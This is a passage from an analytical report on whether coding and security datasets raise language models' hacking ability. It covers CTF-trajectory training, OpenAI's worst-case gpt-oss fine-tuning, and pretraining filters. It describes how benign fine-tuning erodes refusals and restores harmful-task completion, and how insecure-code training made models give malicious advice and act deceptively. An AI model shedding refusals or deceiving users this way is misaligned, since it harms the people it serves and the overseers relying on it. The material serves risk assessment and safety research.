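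So reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do before, but this does not establish how often it does so in practice. The test problems in that experiment came from the same narrow family as the 742 training problems, and the trained models still did badly when a problem needed a different kind of strategy. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) found that current methods made only modest progress on maths problems that the base models fail. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* argues that short training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, while much longer training can add a little real reasoning.

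Offensive tasks usually need an agent that takes many steps, and the evidence that training adds new ability is somewhat stronger for agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. They tested it with 64 attempts at each of 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. The base model solved 77, the model trained by reinforcement learning 81, and a model trained by imitation on the same 200 practice problems 73. Reinforcement learning gained five questions and lost one, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger, because nine questions were solved only by the reinforcement-learning model and one only by the imitation-trained model,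 a split that chance would match about one time in fifty. *KARL* (2026) describes another search agent that, after three rounds of training, scored higher with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen, though sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model could never reach that score.

Zhai and colleagues also gave their agents 100 maths problems, without the search tool. The base model and the model trained by reinforcement learning each solved 84. Whatever the agent had learned about searching did not carry over to maths, and nothing in the dispute so far suggests that practice on programming puzzles would carry over to hacking.

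Distillation trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that a maths model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 did better than its base model however many attempts each was given, which they took as a sign of new ability. Datasets such as OpenCodeReasoning contain similar reasoning, so they are likelier than bare problems and tests to add something a small model lacks. But that ability comes from the stronger model, and R1 has open weights, so an attacker who can run it gains little from a smaller imitation. A distilled dataset offers more to someone who cannot run the stronger model, or who has no access to it because it is closed.

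### From software repair to capture-the-flag tasks

The most direct test of transfer to offence is a side result in *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about training models on hacking trajectories. A language model generated these trajectories from public write-ups of solved CTF challenges, and training on them raised the scores of every model the researchers tried. One of their starting points was SWE-agent-LM, an open-weight agent whose developers had already fine-tuned it on SWE-smith's software-repair trajectories, the training behind the jump to 40.2 percent on bug fixing. Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM on hacking tasks before giving it any security training, and tested the general-purpose Qwen2.5 in the same way.

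The models were tested on the 323 working tasks in InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. Each model had one attempt per task and at most 40 turns. All four models received the same security training, and the table shows the percentage of tasks each solved before and after it.

| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 34.1 → 47.3 | 2.0 → 4.2 | 0 → 7.5 | 10.8 → 16.8 |
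| SWE-agent-LM, 7B | 0 → 46.2 | 0 → 4.7 | 0 → 7.5 | 0 → 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 68.1 → 71.4 | 4.7 → 9.9 | 10.0 → 15.0 | 23.2 → 27.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM, 32B | 34.1 → 71.4 | 4.2 → 6.8 | 5.0 → 17.5 | 12.7 → 26.3 |

Before the security training, SWE-agent-LM, the agent specialised in software repair, was far worse at hacking than the general model. At 32B, it solved 41 tasks and the general model solved 75. The difference is 10.5 points, about three and a half times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Of the 34 tasks separating them, 31 come from the high-school exercises in InterCode-CTF. The general model solved only 13 of the 232 tasks on the two harder benchmarks, so the gap there could not have been large.

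The 7B version of SWE-agent-LM solved nothing. Zhuo and colleagues read its output and found that it failed to follow basic instructions. They concluded that debugging and code-completion skills do not transfer to security work.

The scores after security training suggest that software repair training did not erase what the model knew about hacking. If it had, the model would probably have stayed behind a general model given the same security training. Instead it caught up almost completely. The two models scored the same at 7B and were five tasks apart out of 323 at 32B. More likely, the repair trajectories had left the model with rigid habits, such as a fixed way of writing commands and a fixed idea of what a task looks like, and the security trajectories replaced those habits.

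Such habits can sharply lower an agent's score. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the commands used by agents that had been trained on trajectories, but kept the tasks and command descriptions the same. On a simulated shopping site, the score of one agent, AgentLM-14b, fell from 61.2 to below 5. In some failed runs, agents trained this way kept trying to use the old commands. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored somewhat higher with the new names than with the old ones. The effect was much weaker in some of the other 15 environments.

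Xie and colleagues found that trajectories from OpenAI's o3-mini often had the reasoning in one turn and the command in the next. A model trained on them kept producing reasoning but stopped issuing commands altogether. After the researchers merged each pair of turns into one, the same trajectories worked well as training data.

The Cyber-Zero figures also help test whether software repair training might have made the model better at finding and exploiting flaws, with the improvement hidden because the model could not cope with the test's format. If so, SWE-agent-LM should have pulled ahead once security training had fixed the format problem, but it did not. With 323 tasks, the comparison is not very sensitive, and the results at either size are still consistent with a hidden gain of 5 or 6 points. Security training may also bring any model of a given size to about the same level, regardless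 of its earlier skills, in which case the near tie is weak evidence about what software repair training had added or taken away.

None of this would have mattered much to an attacker choosing a model in 2025, because the general Qwen2.5 was free to download and better at hacking than the version trained on thousands of SWE-smith's repair trajectories. On these benchmarks, the trajectories provided no additional hacking ability.

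The comparison is seriously flawed, however, because SWE-agent-LM started from Qwen2.5-Coder, a variant that Alibaba had trained more heavily on code, and Zhuo and colleagues compared it with the ordinary Qwen2.5. The scores therefore mix the effect of the repair trajectories with any earlier difference between the two variants. Qwen2.5-Coder was already a poor agent. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the untrained 7B version fixed 1.8 percent of the bugs and got stuck repeating itself in about 40 percent of its runs. It might have scored close to zero on CTF tasks too, in which case the repair trajectories did it no harm. A fair test would run Qwen2.5-Coder on the same 323 tasks, with several attempts at each.

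In September 2026, Zongjie Li and colleagues published a better-matched comparison, *Feyospace-v1*, which tested two coding-oriented models made from the same starting model. The starting model solved 19.7 percent of NYU CTF Bench, one coding model solved 4.8 percent, and the other solved 23.4 percent. Those percentages fit 37, 9 and 44 tasks out of 188. The drop is far too large to be chance, but the gain of seven tasks could be. The two models' training recipes differ, so the result does not isolate the effect of the data. It does show that training aimed at coding can make a model much worse at hacking and may sometimes make it slightly better.

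### Willingness to carry out harmful requests

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, which affects whether it will help with an attack but not how well it can. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) attributes this finding to Qi and colleagues (2023) and to He and colleagues (2024), who found that harmless examples weaken refusals more if they resemble harmful ones in the model's internal representations.

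Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Most training runs used only 1,600 examples and adjusted a small add-on to the weights rather than the weights themselves. One of the five datasets was Code-Alpaca, a collection of short coding instructions with answers. This kind of training on Code-Alpaca raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with by at least 10 points in 15 of 21 runs, and the median rise was 15 points.

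The effect was not specific to coding data. Alpaca and Dolly, two sets of general instructions, each raised compliance by a median of 22 points. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect on refusals, although the maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. The effect seems to depend on whether the data look like a user giving assorted instructions to an obliging assistant. CodeContests resembles the maths problems more than Code-Alpaca in this respect, so it may weaken refusals less, but Cao and colleagues did not test contest data.

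They also tested whether the fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Just after the model read the request, the probe separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92 percent of the harmful requests. The separation shrank just before the answer began, most of all in the models that had stopped refusing. So the information that a request is harmful remains after fine-tuning but has less influence on the answer.

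Cao and colleagues measured only compliance, and a compliant answer may not be useful. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, measured whether agents completed harmful tasks. They fine-tuned five models on harmless coding-agent data and tested them on RedCode-Exec, a set of risky coding tasks such as deleting important system files. All five models completed more of these tasks after fine-tuning.

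| Model | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Weaker refusals account for only part of these results, which Hahm and colleagues present as a loss of safety. Qwen2.5-7B refused 3 percentage points fewer tasks but completed 28 points more, so most of the increase must come from tasks that it had not refused before but had failed to finish. Completion rose more than refusals fell in every one of the five models except GLM-4-9B.

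Here, ordinary coding data did make models more capable of doing harm. This should be weighed against the Cyber-Zero result, but the tasks are very different. A CTF challenge requires the agent to discover a flaw and work out how to use it, whereas RedCode-Exec mainly requires it to carry out a harmful instruction with working code, which takes much the same skill as carrying out a harmless one. Anyone able to fine-tune a model could delete the files without its help.

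### Training on insecure code

In 2025 work summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities, which the users in the examples had not asked for. The models went on to write insecure code and to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

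Control models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the change. Models also did not change when their training examples presented insecure code as teaching material. Flaws in the code were therefore evidently not enough either, and it mattered that the assistant was inserting them without telling users, who had not asked for them.

*Follow the Gradient* describes one explanation by Wang and colleagues for the spread. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad behaviour converge on a similar internal representation of general misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues argue that this broad solution is more stable and fits the training examples better than a narrow rule about writing insecure code.

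The secure-code control is mostly reassuring for publishers of ordinary programming data, but it also gives them a reason to check their datasets for answers with unexplained vulnerabilities. The labelled wrong programs in CodeContests are less of a concern, because a program that gives the wrong answer to a contest problem doesn't expose its user to a hidden danger.

An attacker would gain little from a model trained on vulnerable code, because the training examples do not show how to find vulnerabilities in other people's software or exploit them. A model that deceives people in unrelated conversations is also an unreliable assistant for a criminal. The more plausible danger is that somebody distributes such a model as a normal coding assistant and its users install the flawed code it writes. That requires deliberately bad training data, which an attacker can produce without a published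 programming dataset.

### When weaker refusals help an attacker

Weaker refusals help very little if someone already has a model's weights, because they can train the refusals away directly. *Safety Offset Learning* notes that a small number of harmful examples is a more direct way to do this than harmless data. Many open-weight models also refuse little in the first place. The three in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues refused between 6 and 15 percent of the harmful coding tasks before any further training. If a programming dataset raises such a model's score on offensive tasks by making it more compliant, it provides no marginal uplift, because training on Alpaca or Dolly would have done the same.

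Refusals matter more when the attacker depends on a model that somebody else runs. Some companies let customers fine-tune their closed models and can screen the uploaded examples for harmful content, but an ordinary programming dataset would pass because it has none. Fine-tuning on harmless coding data removed most of Gemini-2.0-flash's refusals but hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's. Attackers could try this even if nobody published another programming dataset, since general instruction data work at least as well. The company also keeps control of the model, so it can monitor customers' requests. The finding by Cao and colleagues suggests that a probe built on the original model could still flag harmful requests after fine-tuning.

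Attackers can also benefit from an honest developer's mistake. If a company fine-tunes an open-weight model on public coding data to make a better assistant, then puts it online without retesting its refusals, people who can't train a model themselves get one that is more capable and less likely to refuse harmful requests. The developer can largely prevent this. Hahm and colleagues found that adding automatically chosen opening words to each of the agent's responses restored many of the refusals in coding agents and reduced their performance on harmless tasks by less than 2 percent. The method works only while the developer runs the model, since anyone who has the weights can leave the opening words out.

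## Experiments that train models on security data

Ordinary programming data have so far shown little sign of making models better at hacking. Researchers who want a model that hacks well use security datasets, which are training data built from tasks such as solved hacking challenges or reproduced vulnerabilities. Their results help estimate how much ordinary data could improve hacking ability. If thousands of worked examples of hacking raise a model's score by ten points, a set of programming contest problems is unlikely to raise it by more.

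### Training on hacking challenges

People who enter CTF competitions often publish write-ups of how they solved a challenge. For Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues collected 6,188 write-ups covering 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions. Most competitions shut down their target machines soon after they end, so the researchers used language models to simulate each challenge. One copy of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, played the competitor, and another imitated the computer's responses. The researchers discarded simulated runs that missed the flag and trained models on 9,464 of the rest.

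After this training, Alibaba's general-purpose model Qwen3-32B solved 108 of the 323 CTF tasks that the researchers also gave SWE-agent-LM, up from 71. The increase, from 22.0 to 33.4 percent, is more than three times its standard error. Of the 37 extra tasks, 15 came from InterCode-CTF, 17 from NYU CTF Bench and 5 from Cybench, the only one of the three with professional-level challenges.

The same team then used real targets instead of a simulation in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They took 658 challenges from Arizona State University's public teaching archive and set them up so that agents could attack them in isolation. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, solved 274 of the challenges between them. The researchers trained models on 486 of the successful trajectories.

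The table shows the percentage of the 323 tasks that each base model solved before training and after training on one of the two datasets.

| Base model | Before | After Cyber-Zero | After CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1 | 29.1 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 |

The size of a dataset is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it. CTF-Dojo has about a twentieth as many trajectories as Cyber-Zero, yet the 32B models trained on the two datasets were only five tasks apart. CTF-Dojo's trajectories came from real machines, where a wrong command fails, and this may be why so few were enough. When Zhuo and colleagues trained a 14B model on only a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, its score on InterCode-CTF fell slightly, from 60.4 to 58.2 percent. Training the same model on CTF-Dojo's 274 challenges raised its score to 71.4 percent.

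### What an attacker could have used instead

Training on either dataset clearly improved performance, but how much the datasets add for an attacker depends on the available alternatives. The next table compares Qwen3-32B, which scored 33.4 percent after Cyber-Zero training, with four models that had none of this training.

| Alternative | Score | Lead of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 39.0% or 43.3% | −5.6 or −9.9 points |
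| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 37.2% | −3.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open-weight, much larger) | 30.3% | 3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B (open-weight, same size) | 23.2% | 10.2 points |

The higher figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from the Cyber-Zero paper and the lower one from the CTF-Dojo paper, whose separate scores for the three benchmarks do add up to 39.0. On either figure, someone who could freely use a Claude model had no reason to use the trained model. Someone who could run DeepSeek-V3 could gain about three points, or ten tasks, less than the standard error of the difference. Only someone who had no access to a closed model and couldn't run anything larger than a 32B model could gain the full ten points. With CTF-Dojo, each gain would have been 1.5 points smaller.

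DeepSeek-V3 is hard to treat as a separate alternative to these datasets, because it also generated much of their data. A group that could run it could have used it to make its own training set from the same public write-ups. A finished dataset would mainly have saved such a group computing costs, which Zhuo and colleagues call substantial for a collection as large as Cyber-Zero.

These results describe the situation in 2025. Closed models have since nearly solved these benchmarks, so neither dataset would now measurably help an attacker with unrestricted access to such a model.

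Training on nearly ten thousand hacking trajectories raised Qwen3-32B's score by 11 points, putting it about three points ahead of the best open-weight model in the comparison. The software-repair trajectories used to train SWE-agent-LM produced no visible gain on the same tasks. None of the experiments so far gives a reason to expect contest problems to help more than repair trajectories.

The CTF-Dojo paper may also remove the main objection to that software-repair result, which was that SWE-agent-LM was built on Qwen2.5-Coder but compared with the ordinary Qwen2.5. It lists identical baseline scores, at all three sizes, under the name Qwen2.5-Coder. If that label is correct, the comparison was fair, and training on the repair trajectories did make the model worse at hacking, at least until it had some security training.

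### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI ran a similar experiment with far greater resources but saw much less improvement. Before the company released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as good at hacking as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, first-rate reinforcement learning software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

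The researchers trained gpt-oss by reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag tasks, some at high-school or university level and some with no assigned level, and kept the professional-level tasks for the final test. The trained model did slightly better on that test than the original, but the difference was within the error bars, and both scored below OpenAI's o3. The researchers also trained gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and separately had it propose several next steps and choose among them. Neither method raised its score by more than four percentage points.

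The evaluation also included five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. Every model, including o3, scored 0 percent without hints. A test on which every model scores zero can't detect a small improvement, so these results show only that the training did not produce a large one.

The same approach had worked in biology, where Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the gain to the model no longer refusing and learning to use a web browser. Neither change helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, and even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74 percent of its attempts and found something useful by browsing in only 4 percent.

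The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, made too little use of hints and dropped promising approaches too early. Lack of security knowledge was a less common cause.

### Why the results differ

The number of tasks doesn't explain the difference. CTF-Dojo's trajectories cover only 274 challenges, about as many as OpenAI's 264, and training on them raised Qwen3-32B's score by almost ten points. The choice of reinforcement learning over imitation doesn't explain it either, because OpenAI also tried imitation, with a teacher model that was presumably better at hacking than DeepSeek-V3.

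The choice of tests explains part of the difference in results. OpenAI had used the easier tasks for training, so it could measure progress only on the professional ones. If Zhuo and colleagues had also tested only on the professional tasks in Cybench, they would have seen Qwen3-32B go from solving 2 of 40 tasks to solving 7. That gain of 12.5 percentage points is less than twice its standard error if the two scores are independent, so a careful author might well have described it as within the error bars.

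OpenAI also counted a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, while the Cyber-Zero scores are based on one attempt per task. Counting any success in 12 attempts hides most gains in reliability. For example, doubling the success rate per attempt from 20 to 40 percent raises the chance of at least one success only from 93 to 99.8 percent. On NYU CTF Bench, Cyber-Zero's trained 14B model still beat the untrained one at every number of attempts up to five, but five attempts are too few to show whether the untrained model would eventually have caught up.

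The rest of the difference probably comes from the base models. Zhuo and colleagues write that most open models of the time were poor at planning over many steps and at using tools. After training, their own models handled messy output better and got stuck less often. Qwen3's score therefore rose both because it learned to work as an agent and because it learned to hack. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively in agent work before the experiment, so its score could rise only from learning to hack.

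Wallace and colleagues give roughly this explanation, but it is incomplete. If gpt-oss still failed mostly because it lacked general agent skill, it had much left to learn, and training on 264 exercises did not give it that skill.

### Whether gains shrink as base models improve

If this explanation is right, security data should add less to each new generation of base models. In *Feyospace-v1*, Li and colleagues raised the CyberGym scores of three open-weight models by 41.5, 21.0 and 8.7 points, and the model that started strongest gained the least.

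The Qwen3 results don't show this pattern. With CTF-Dojo, the 8B and 14B models each gained 5.6 points and the 32B model gained 9.9. With Cyber-Zero, the gains were 9.9, 9.0 and 11.4 points. The extra gain at 32B is about the size of its standard error, so it is weak evidence that stronger models benefit more. All three models were also weak at hacking before this training, and the hypothesis is mainly about strong models.

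*CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger exception. It built training tasks from public records of real vulnerabilities and used them to train Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion parameters and is far bigger than gpt-oss. With an hour for each CyberGym task, the model solved 29.6 percent before training and 58.1 percent afterwards, a gain of 28.5 points.

Although Qwen 3.5 is a large model, it started behind two other open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7, which scored 43.3 and 51.7 percent on the same test with no special training. Part of what it lacked seems to have been a method for analysing vulnerabilities. The teacher, GLM 5.2, worked from a written procedure, and after training Qwen 3.5 followed much the same procedure without having seen it. The training tasks also had the same form as the test, whereas OpenAI's exercises differed in form from its cyber ranges.

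Under the marginal test, the uplift is 6.4 points, the trained model's lead over Kimi K2.7, rather than 28.5. That lead depends on the agent software. When the software kept the full history of a run instead of condensing it, the trained model's score fell to 52.1 percent, a drop nearly as large as the lead. The uplift could be greater than 6.4 points if someone trained Kimi K2.7 on the same data. It would be zero for an attacker with unrestricted use of a leading closed model, since Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored higher than the trained model.

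The most direct test of the hypothesis concerns defence. In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) planted 1,034 vulnerabilities in 80 real software projects and trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on the same tasks. They then measured how many vulnerabilities each model could repair on two benchmarks, SEC-bench, which uses the same programming languages as the training data, and PatchEval, which uses others. The table gives the percentage repaired before and after training on trajectories from GPT-5.4-mini. For PatchEval, it gives the stricter of two scores.

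| Model | SEC-bench | PatchEval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B (smallest) | 6.0 → 9.3 | 2.6 → 9.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7 → 16.7 | 3.9 → 12.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0 → 72.7 | 12.2 → 14.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (the teacher) | 74.0 | 13.0 |

The strongest base model, with 31B parameters, gained most on SEC-bench and least on PatchEval. The teacher's scores explain this. On SEC-bench, the 31B model started 16 points behind its teacher and closed nearly all of that gap. On PatchEval, it started less than a point behind, so it had little left to imitate. The two smaller models started more than 65 points behind on SEC-bench and gained only a few points, probably because they were too weak to follow the teacher's approach.

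So the gain may depend more on how far the base model trails its teacher than on how good the base model is, provided it is good enough to learn. There are exceptions. Qwen 3.5 ended up well ahead of its teacher, GLM 5.2, which is possible because the researchers kept only the teacher's successes, and gpt-oss gained almost nothing from imitating a precursor of o3. Still, the pattern suggests why security data might matter less to attackers over time. As open-weight models improve, better teachers become harder to find, and the best candidates are closed models whose owners can refuse or monitor the work.

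The hypothesis that gains from this training shrink as models improve is plausible for models that already work well as agents, but it has not been shown to hold generally. Part of the effect is arithmetic, since a model that already solves 90 percent of a benchmark can gain at most 10 points on it. None of these studies trained a weak, a middling and a frontier-level model on the same offensive data and tested them on tasks hard enough for all three.

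### Very small models

Security training might matter most for small models, because they start with little skill and almost anyone can run them. Without it, they do badly on realistic work. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reports tests of twelve open-weight set-ups on ten CyberGym tasks, with three attempts at each. No model below 27 billion parameters solved any of the tasks that separated the better models from the worse. The models usually had the right idea about the flaw from the start, but failed to build an input that triggered it. Some much smaller models can do simpler jobs. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) found that some models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer could write basic code for use after a break-in, though they judged such models still too demanding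 for widespread use in malware.

Training on a narrow task can greatly improve a model's performance on that task. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters for privilege escalation, which means turning an ordinary user's account on a machine into full control of it. They used computer-generated practice machines and trained the model first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. They tested it on 12 scenarios, with ten runs of each and a limit of 20 rounds of commands. The model succeeded in 40.8 percent of runs before training, 79.2 percent after imitation and 93.3 percent after reinforcement learning.

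Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every run, so the small model offers no uplift in success rate to someone who can use Claude for this. The small model beat Gemma 4 31B, an untrained open-weight model nearly eight times its size, by 12.5 points. Normann and colleagues estimate that each success cost about 1/83 as much as with Claude, and that the savings would pay for the training after roughly 700 successes. The model also runs on a single consumer graphics card, where no provider sees the requests. The researchers want this privacy for defenders with confidential data, but it would also help an attacker hide malicious requests.

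The skill carried over poorly to unfamiliar kinds of weakness. Ten of the 12 scenarios belonged to families of weakness that the model had practised on, although the researchers had removed from the training data every name, password and file path that appeared in the test. They left one family out of training, and the model failed eight of its ten runs on that family and none of its runs on the others. If practice on one kind of privilege escalation barely carries over to another, practice on contest problems is unlikely to teach either.

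*Pen-Strategist* (2026) similarly reports that a 14B model, after reinforcement learning, slightly outperformed GPT-5 in total successes on picoCTF challenges when each model planned the work for the same agent. These are high-school exercises, so the narrow lead is little evidence of how the model would perform on harder targets.

Attackers can also improve a model without any outside dataset. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, with no help from other models or data. They used repeated attempts, longer runs, revised prompts and workflows, and training on the model's own successes. Performance on InterCode-CTF rose by more than 40 percent relative to its starting value. The test had only 36 tasks and the set-up differed from Cyber-Zero's, so the two gains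 aren't directly comparable. But hacking tasks suit this kind of self-improvement because success is easy to check, so an unmodified base model is too weak a baseline for measuring what published data adds.

### Leaked answers and artificial targets

CTF challenges and their solutions are public, so a base model's pretraining data may include them. Zhuo and colleagues left out write-ups from every competition in their benchmarks, and for CTF-Dojo they removed three overlapping challenges by hand. OpenAI blocked websites that held solutions to its tasks. These precautions keep answers out of the new training data or the browser, but they can't remove what a model learned during pretraining. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns about training and test tasks from overlapping competitions and calls for standard ways to keep them apart.

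Answers remembered from pretraining would raise a model's scores both before and after training, so they need not exaggerate the gain. They could exaggerate it if training taught the model to use a solution it only half remembered. A correct flag doesn't show how the model got it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that a model may exploit the flaw, recall a published solution, find a write-up or guess, and it presents software that examines the record of each run to tell these apart. CyberFactory's training tasks come from the same kind of public record as CyberGym's tasks, and any overlap between the two would inflate the 58.1 percent. The practice machines that Normann and colleagues generated are the best protection against remembered answers and overlapping tasks in any of these studies.

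Even when a model captures a CTF flag legitimately, it has done less than a real attack would require. The flaw in a CTF challenge was planted to be found, and nobody is defending the target. Lbath and colleagues describe such tasks as idealised and say they transfer poorly to real software. CyberGym uses real software, but its tasks describe the vulnerability to the model, and triggering a vulnerability is well short of taking over a machine.

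OpenAI's cyber ranges resembled an attack more closely, and every model failed them without hints. That result is out of date, since the strongest closed models now complete much harder ranges unaided. Repeating the worst-case training on a current open-weight model would be more informative than it was in 2025, because the model might score above zero on a range before the training.

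## Experiments that leave data out of training

The experiments described so far added data to a model and measured what changed. Researchers can also train a model without certain data. If that model lacks an ability that an otherwise identical model trained on those data has, and gains it when someone supplies the missing data, then those data provide uplift. If the ability appears anyway, the model must have learned it from the rest of its training data. These experiments are expensive because each comparison requires training a new model. Most of them concern biology or medicine.

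### Removing hazardous biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The training data differed in how much text it included about biology that might help someone make a weapon. To find that text, the researchers used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 documents on such topics. Their stricter filter removed every document containing two or more of the terms, or 8.4 percent of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a milder version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared about half of them. The researchers used slightly more of the remaining text twice when training the filtered models, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

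The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to weapons work. A model can score 46 percent by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a version that did not display the options, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in the models' general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

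The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens, which amounted to two passes through a collection of hazard-related papers. The filtering remained effective for the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much training as it took to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

Filtering out the text clearly removed the knowledge, but giving some of it back through fine-tuning did not readily restore it. If the removed documents were of average length, the stricter filter took out about 47 billion tokens over the two stages, roughly 150 times what the fine-tuning supplied, though much of the removed text was surely harmless biology. Fine-tuning on a small set of papers is evidently a poor substitute for training on the subject throughout pretraining.

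O'Brien and colleagues do not think 10,000 steps would stop a determined attacker, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good data. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a publisher who released a comparable collection of truly dangerous material would save attackers that expense. The researchers withheld the documents their filter removed.

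The filtered models could still use facts they had never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues gave one a paper's abstract, it could answer questions about the abstract well. An agent that can search the web might therefore make up for much of what its training left out, although a person could search without the agent.

### Why halving the biology data in gpt-oss changed little

OpenAI saw no such effect in gpt-oss. It had cut several biology datasets in the model's pretraining data by about half and reused an earlier filter for hazardous material. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model that performs about as well on general tests. Wallace and colleagues trained o4-mini to stop refusing, so that refusals would not distort the comparison, and expected it to do better than gpt-oss at biology, but it did not. They suggested that an attacker might also gain little, at least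 in the short term, by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

The most likely reason for the difference is that removing half of the documents has a very different effect from removing all of them. A fact that appears in twenty documents still appears in about ten after a random half is cut. An experiment in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) happened to test something close to this. Its filter could recognise only half of the documents on four specialised subjects, so the rest stayed in the training data. The filtered model still predicted text on those subjects as well as an unfiltered model had 85 percent of the way through its training.

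The OpenAI comparison was also much less controlled, because gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate models with different training. Their other differences could easily hide a modest effect of the biology data. The choice of tests may also matter, because WMDP-Bio mostly covers factual knowledge, while OpenAI's biology tests include finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. A model that reasons well can perhaps find such mistakes despite a gap in its knowledge.

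Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from the two results in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the effect of filtering may depend on how developers do it. They add that precise comparison is hard because developers often do not say how much data they removed. The gpt-oss result is weak evidence against thorough filtering, because OpenAI tested only a partial cut. It is more informative about the effect of removing a single dataset. If halving a model's biology training data makes no visible difference, removing one collection of contest problems from trillions of tokens of code probably would not either.

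### Filtering single tokens

Dropping whole documents discards harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) instead uses a classifier to label each token. In one version, the model still receives the unwanted tokens as input but is not trained to predict them. A stronger version replaces them with a placeholder. The researchers could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical content as a stand-in for dangerous content and tried to keep the rest of biology.

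With tokens replaced in its training data, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, needed about 7,000 times as much computing power as an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. With whole documents filtered out, it needed about 30 times as much. The model lost a little of its ability in biology and no measurable ability in other sciences. The method depended heavily on good labels, and even a small rise in the classifier's error rate made it much less effective.

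*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further by training a model to get worse at medical text while it learned everything else. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the one-billion-parameter version needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as a model that had only had its data filtered. Both methods could in principle work on security text, but both studies were about medicine.

### Removing security knowledge

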